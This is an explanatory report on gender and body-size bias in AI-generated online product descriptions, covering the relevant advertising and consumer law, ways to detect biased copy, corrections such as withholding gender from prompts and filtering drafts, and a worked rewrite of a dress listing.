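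Advertisers that use AI must still follow the advertising code. The ASA reiterated in its 2025 annual report that the same standards apply however a business creates or delivers an advertisement, according to Mondaq. When the ASA investigated sexualised advertisements for the shopping site Temu, Temu said a Google algorithm had selected the products from over a million descriptions and images, Campaign Asia reported. The ASA still told Temu to prepare its future advertisements responsibly.

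Sellers may be responsible for advertisements they have never seen. RPC's *ASA rules against brand for an ad it had never seen* (2025) describes a case in which another website automatically turned an eBay listing for e-cigarettes into a Google advertisement. The seller, Golden Vape, said it had never advertised through Google, but the ASA held it responsible under the code's rules on nicotine. A business that publishes eBay's generated text on its own listing has a weaker defence, since it could have read and edited it. But the code doesn't cover private classified advertisements, so it probably doesn't apply to a person selling one old dress.

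Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits businesses from misleading consumers about a product in a way likely to affect the average consumer's decision. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a similar test, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. These laws apply whether a person or a model wrote the claim.

Consumer law is better suited to false statements about fit than to stereotypes. A size 4 dress described as "a great fit for most" is unlikely to mislead the average shopper, because the size appears in the same sentence. Saying that stretch jeans suit "bodies of all shapes and sizes" is riskier, since a buyer may reasonably believe the fabric will stretch to fit. The promise that a "nude" bra will disappear under a white shirt could also mislead a woman whose skin doesn't match it. But "ideal for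 regular-sized women" may be accurate about the garment, and consumer law doesn't prohibit accurate statements that make some people feel abnormal.

These laws apply to businesses. Someone in Britain who buys from a private seller can still rely on the Sale of Goods Act 1979, which requires goods to match their description, but a size 4 dress still matches its description when the listing adds vague praise. It is less clear whether a marketplace shares liability when its own tool wrote the misleading sentence and the seller only accepted it.

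Since January 2024, department stores in California that sell toys or childcare items have had to keep a gender-neutral section with a reasonable selection of them. California's *Civil Code section 55.8* limits this duty to physical stores of companies with at least 500 employees across their California department stores. *CA AB1084* sets a maximum penalty of $250 for a first violation and $500 for a later one.

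An earlier draft of the California law would also have required retailers' websites to have a "kids", "unisex" or "gender neutral" section, with a penalty of $1,000. According to a University of San Diego guide, the first version also covered clothing, but legislators soon removed that part. Even these broader drafts dealt with where a shop displays a product, so a store could have complied and still described every doll as being for girls.

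The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, which do not include writing sales copy. Kelly and colleagues expect product descriptions to be seen as a minimal or limited risk under such rules, and argue that the long-term effects deserve more attention.

The Act's transparency rules are more relevant. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output as AI-generated in a form machines can detect. It exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. A generator that turns a few catalogue fields into three sentences of promotional copy would probably not be exempt. The provider is the company that develops the system or puts its own name on it, which could be the marketplace but would not normally be the seller. The Act originally set August 2026 as the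 starting date for this requirement, but the European Commission later proposed more time for systems already on the market.

A business that publishes AI-generated text must disclose that it is AI-generated only if the text informs the public on matters of public interest, which a dress description is unlikely to do. A shopper in Paris may therefore see no notice that a model wrote the description. Correctly marking the description as AI-generated also doesn't prevent it from recommending the dress to "regular-sized women".

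## Ways to detect and correct biased product copy

Some faults in product copy are visible in a single sentence, while others appear only when many descriptions are compared, so no single test finds them all. Corrections are harder to assess because, as of December 2026, nobody appears to have measured how well any of them work on product descriptions. The evidence comes from other kinds of generated text.

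### What each detection method catches

| Method | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | Known wording, in any number of texts | The same idea in new words |
| Count of gendered words | Repetition, and genders that the record doesn't mention | Stereotypes without gendered words, such as "show off your curves" |
| Counterfactual pairs | Differences between men's and women's versions | Faults that both versions share |
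| Second model as judge | Faults in new words | Patterns across many texts |
| Expert review | Faults that nobody has listed yet | Rare faults, since experts read few texts |

eBay's models used phrases such as "all shapes and sizes" about equally often for men's and women's clothing. Counterfactual pairs would probably miss this fault, while a phrase list finds it in seconds. With the children's jeans it is the other way round. "Toughest" is a harmless word by itself, and only the comparison of the boys' and girls' versions revealed a stereotype.

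The phrase lists came from expert review, which is too slow to use on everything. A reviewer would have to read about 3,000 random descriptions to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs in one description in a thousand, whereas each of the four experts in the eBay study read 30. Human readers also disagree. For *Towards Fair Rankings* (2025), groups of three annotators judged whether documents were biased towards men, biased towards women, or neutral. The researchers excluded people who failed too many test questions, but agreement was still only moderate, at 0.575 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

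Any of these methods should examine text that a model has written for the task, not its answers to questions about gender. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked eight models who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks, then had them write film scripts, podcasts and other media about a person doing each one. Among the five general-purpose models, about 16% of cooks were male in the answers, compared with 79% in the media. For India and Nigeria, the shift towards men was large in Hindi and Yoruba but small in English, so a marketplace that tests only its English copy could miss a problem on its sites in other languages.

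### A second model as judge

A model judge can flag "a great fit for most" even if nobody has put the phrase on a list. Kumar, Sahay and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Biases*, found that model judgements of bias aligned with human ones. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), however, two judge models answering questions about gender in 100 narratives agreed with the majority of four annotators only 69% to 86% of the time, depending on the question. People also disagree with each other, and *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with two human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other.

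When a fault is rare, even a good judge can raise more false alarms than correct ones. eBay's two models named an unsupported gender in 88 of 100,000 descriptions. A judge that caught all 88 but wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would raise about 2,000 false alarms, or about 23 for every real case.

Judges can also compare counterfactual pairs. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, had 13 models write persuasive messages from prompts that differed only in whether the recipient was female or male. GPT-4o then compared each pair in 19 categories, such as affection and directness, on a scale from −3 to 3. A judge may favour whichever text it reads first, so GPT-4o scored every pair in both orders, and the researchers combined the results:

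score = (e₁ − e₂) / 2

Here e₁ is the score with the message to a woman first, and e₂ is the score with the message to a man first. If the message to the woman is warmer by 1 point, and the judge always adds 1 point to whichever text comes first, then e₁ is 2 and e₂ is 0, and the formula gives the correct answer, 1.

The models generally wrote more affectionately and politely to women and more directly to men. Human annotators, who checked only texts from Llama 3.3, saw the same broad difference. A different judge model produced a similar pattern across the 19 categories, with correlations of 0.85 for personal messages and 0.81 for political arguments. The same method could measure the size of the differences in eBay's counterfactual pairs.

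Poor spelling can skew an AI judge's verdicts. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, gave four judges short texts about two people and a question that invited a stereotype, such as which worker lacked stamina. The judges had to decide which person the text pointed to, if either. The researchers then added typos, slang spellings and missing punctuation designed to leave the meaning intact. At a realistic level of noise, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on about 2% of the texts, and the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B on up to 12%. Three of the four judges were significantly more likely to switch from a neutral verdict to a biased one than the reverse.

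The eBay study doesn't compare generated descriptions with human-written ones. In such a comparison, a judge whose bias ratings are affected by spelling errors could make sellers' copy look more biased than it is, because sellers misspell words more often than models do.

### What a check of 200 descriptions can prove

The eBay study relied on GPT-4o to judge descriptions for bias. The model flagged 120 and passed 7,407. The first author checked a random 200 of the passed descriptions and found no bias, but a sample of that size could miss some biased ones.

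If a share m of the passed descriptions were biased, the chance of finding none in a random 200 would be

(1 − m)²⁰⁰

The chance is 37% if m is 0.5% (37 missed descriptions) and 5% if m is 1.5% (111 missed descriptions). At the usual 95% confidence level, the check therefore rules out rates above about 1.5% but not lower ones.

At least 98.5% of the passed descriptions were therefore probably fine. Kelly and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o had a low false negative rate, meaning it missed few of the biased descriptions, but the check can't establish this. If GPT-4o caught 120 biased descriptions and missed 111, it missed 48% of them. To show that it missed no more than one in ten, the author would have had to read about 1,500 passed descriptions without finding any bias.

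A phrase search of all 7,407 descriptions would have been an additional test that took less work. A second reader would also have helped, since the author knew that GPT-4o had passed the descriptions being read.

The evidence that GPT-4o raised few false alarms is stronger, because the experts made specific comments about bias on the vast majority of the 120 descriptions. However, they had been told that annotators had already flagged the texts, which may have encouraged them to find something wrong.

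### Removing gender labels: toys at Amazon and Target

The most drastic way to correct a catalogue is to drop its gendered categories, as the US retailer Target did for toys. In *Fire Dragon and Unicorn Princess*, Raj and Ekstrand (2022) compared Target's search engine with Amazon's. They took a list of toys that earlier research and campaigns had classed as stereotypically for boys, for girls or neutral, and searched for each toy in three ways, for example "dolls for kids", "dolls for girls" and "dolls for boys".

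The overlap between two sets of results was the number of products in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of ten with five products in common score 5/15, or 0.33. If the results for "kids" overlapped more with those for girls than with those for boys, the toy counted as leaning towards girls.

Raj and Ekstrand report that, of the toys that leaned most strongly toward one gender, 97% at Amazon and 72% at Target leaned the way the stereotype predicts. Neutral toys seem to be counted differently in the two percentages. In the published lists of 40 toys per shop, 38 toys (95%) match the stereotype at Amazon and 29 (72%) at Target. A few of the labels are also doubtful, such as toy animals, which count as a boys' toy at Amazon and a girls' toy at Target although the source list has them as neutral.

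The lower figure for Target isn't good evidence that its policy worked, because nobody measured its search results before the change. Many of its overlap scores are also simple fractions such as 0.33 and 0.5, which suggests that some searches returned only a few products. With so few, chance could easily link a toy to the wrong gender, and wrestling figures and toy helicopters were indeed scored as girls' toys.

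The associations clearly remained after the gender categories were removed, because toys with random gender leanings would match the stereotype no more than about half the time. Raj and Ekstrand suggest that a search engine can keep implicit gender categories after a shop removes the visible ones. It could learn which toys go with "girls" from product titles alone, and perhaps from shoppers' clicks.

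Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison since 2022, but studies of other systems have also found that removing explicit labels isn't enough. When Pessach and Poblete trained word embeddings on gender-inclusive toy listings, about half of the gender association remained. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that subtle features of a user's language influenced models more than explicit markers of gender such as names. Product records may contain similar cues. One blouse title in the eBay study includes "flowy pink mauve paisley bell sleeve", which suggests a woman even without the department.

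Smaller changes to a catalogue might be more useful. Software could leave a missing size type blank instead of treating it as "regular", and fields for bust and waist measurements would give a language model accurate information about fit. No published study has tested either idea.

### Changing what the model reads and learns

**Withholding gender.** A marketplace can keep a product's gender department for its filters but leave it out of the prompt when it makes no difference to the product, as with most sunglasses. If the men's and women's records are otherwise identical, any difference between their descriptions will then be due to chance. No other correction guarantees this. The software must also remove gender from the title and category path, since records such as the New Balance one repeat it there. Partial removal may achieve little, because other details in the prompt don't necessarily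 weaken a gender cue. In Islam's study of climate messages, the differences between texts for men and women grew when the prompt also included a theme and a region.

A model can guess a gender even when the prompt doesn't give one, as GPT-3.5 did with the baby bottle. For jeans and fitted jackets, where the department matters, software could add it to the finished text in a fixed phrase such as "women's cut".

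General instructions to be fair have not worked well. Kazemi and colleagues compared the gender of the characters that models invented with what people in each country had said about who does each job. For GPT-5.1, the correlation was 0.45. It fell to −0.22 when the researchers asked for balanced representation and to −0.09 when they told the model not to default to a man, because in both cases the model chose too many women. Asking it to match real demographics avoided this but did not reliably improve the results.

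Changing the prompt does not always reduce bias. Two changes to hiring prompts were ineffective in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). In *The LLM Wears Prada*, many stereotyped product associations remained despite an instruction to avoid stereotypes. *Auto-Search and Refinement* (2025) shows that hand-written instructions to reduce bias can also lower the quality of responses, partly by bringing gender into answers where it is irrelevant.

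These results are only partly relevant to shops, because a description of a saucepan doesn't need to mention a person, whereas a script about a cook needs a character, usually of some gender. An instruction such as "give the size and measurements, and don't say whom the item suits" is also much more specific than a request for balance. I expect it to work better, although nobody has published a test.

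Fine-tuning on inclusive text could change a model's underlying associations. Kazemi and colleagues tested two models with the same base architecture, UlizaLlama3 for Kenya and N-ATLaS for Nigeria. UlizaLlama3's developers had tuned it on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers, and it was the only one of the eight models whose stories leaned more towards women than its direct answers did. N-ATLaS leaned towards men. The two models also differ in language, so the training text may not explain the whole contrast. Nobody has reported fine-tuning a description generator on inclusive copy and counting the faults before and after.

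### Filtering and seller review

A filter checks each draft and has the model write another if it finds a fault. Let p be the share of drafts with a fault and r the share of those that the filter catches. If it never rejects a harmless draft, the share of published descriptions with the fault is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

If 20% of drafts are biased and a filter removes 90% of those, 2.4% of the published descriptions will still be biased. If it removes only half, 11.1% will be. A shop that uses the same phrase list to filter its descriptions and to measure bias in them will find none in either case, so it needs a different method for the measurement.

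Filters that check one draft at a time can't correct differences between groups. For calls to action, a simpler remedy is to have software add the same one to every description, or to none, which removes the gap between men's and women's products.

Sellers can catch errors that software can't, because only they have the garment and can see whether a "nude" bra is beige or brown. But a seller reads one description at a time and won't notice that the whole site describes boys' jeans as tough and girls' jeans as flattering. Sellers may also accept the generated text as it is. In the experiment with career plans, the biased assistant's stereotypes ended up in the students' essays. A specific question, such as "Does this waistband really fit every size?", would probably help more than a general reminder to check the text, but there are no published results for either.

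### A corrected description

Suppose a seller lists a second-hand midi dress in the women's department. The record gives the size as M, the pattern as red floral and the fabric as stretch cotton. The dress measures 38 inches at the bust and 46 in length, and its fitted waist stretches from 31 inches to 34. A model writes:

> This floral midi dress in size M is suitable for women of all sizes. Designed exclusively for women, it has a fitted waist that will show off your curves. The stretch cotton dress measures 38 inches at the bust, 31 at the waist and 46 in length. Order today!

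The example is invented, but its three faults closely follow wording from eBay's models. The body-size list that Kelly and colleagues used would catch only "all sizes". A corrected version might read:

> This women's midi dress in size M has a red floral print and a fitted waist. It measures 38 inches at the bust and is 46 inches long. The cotton has some give, so the waist stretches from 31 to 34 inches. Order today!

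The "all sizes" claim was meant to promote the stretch fabric. The new sentence still promotes it, but gives a range that a buyer can compare with her own measurements or a dress she already owns.

"Designed exclusively for women" becomes "women's". This keeps the department and drops the suggestion that nobody else should wear the dress.

The phrase about curves is removed because it assumes a body shape. "Fitted waist" already describes the fit, and the print gives the buyer another reason to like the dress. "Order today!" can stay because a call to action is a problem only if the shop uses it more for one group's products than for another's.

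### What correction can cost

A filter that deleted every reference to bodies would make some clothes harder to find for the people who need them. A pregnant shopper may search for "maternity", and "plus" tells a woman which size range a dress belongs to. The deletion test for gendered words also works here. Without "maternity", a shopper wouldn't know that a pair of jeans has room for a bump, so the word should stay. "Perfect for any glowing mom-to-be" can be cut because it adds no information about the jeans.

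Marketplaces can avoid much of this loss by keeping such terms in titles and catalogue fields, where searches and filters can still use them. This is harder for clothes designed for nonbinary people, because on Google, terms such as "Non-binary fit" appear only in the title or description. A filter that removed all gendered terms from free text would therefore harm these listings more than men's or women's listings.

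Neutral copy can also be dull. Raj, Milton and Ekstrand (2021) noticed a similar problem with products in *Pink for Princesses, Blue for Superheroes*. Amazon's top result for "pencil boxes for kids" was plain, while the boxes for girls had unicorns and rainbows and those for boys had superheroes and sea creatures. Children who wanted an attractive box were likely to end up with a gendered one. Shops could create the same problem in product copy if they simply delete whatever is lively. They could instead give everyone the same lively reasons to buy, such as by describing both boys' and girls' jeans as tough enough for an adventure.

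It is unknown how much correcting biased product descriptions would affect sales and returns. A marketplace could test this by showing half of its visitors the original description and the other half the corrected one.
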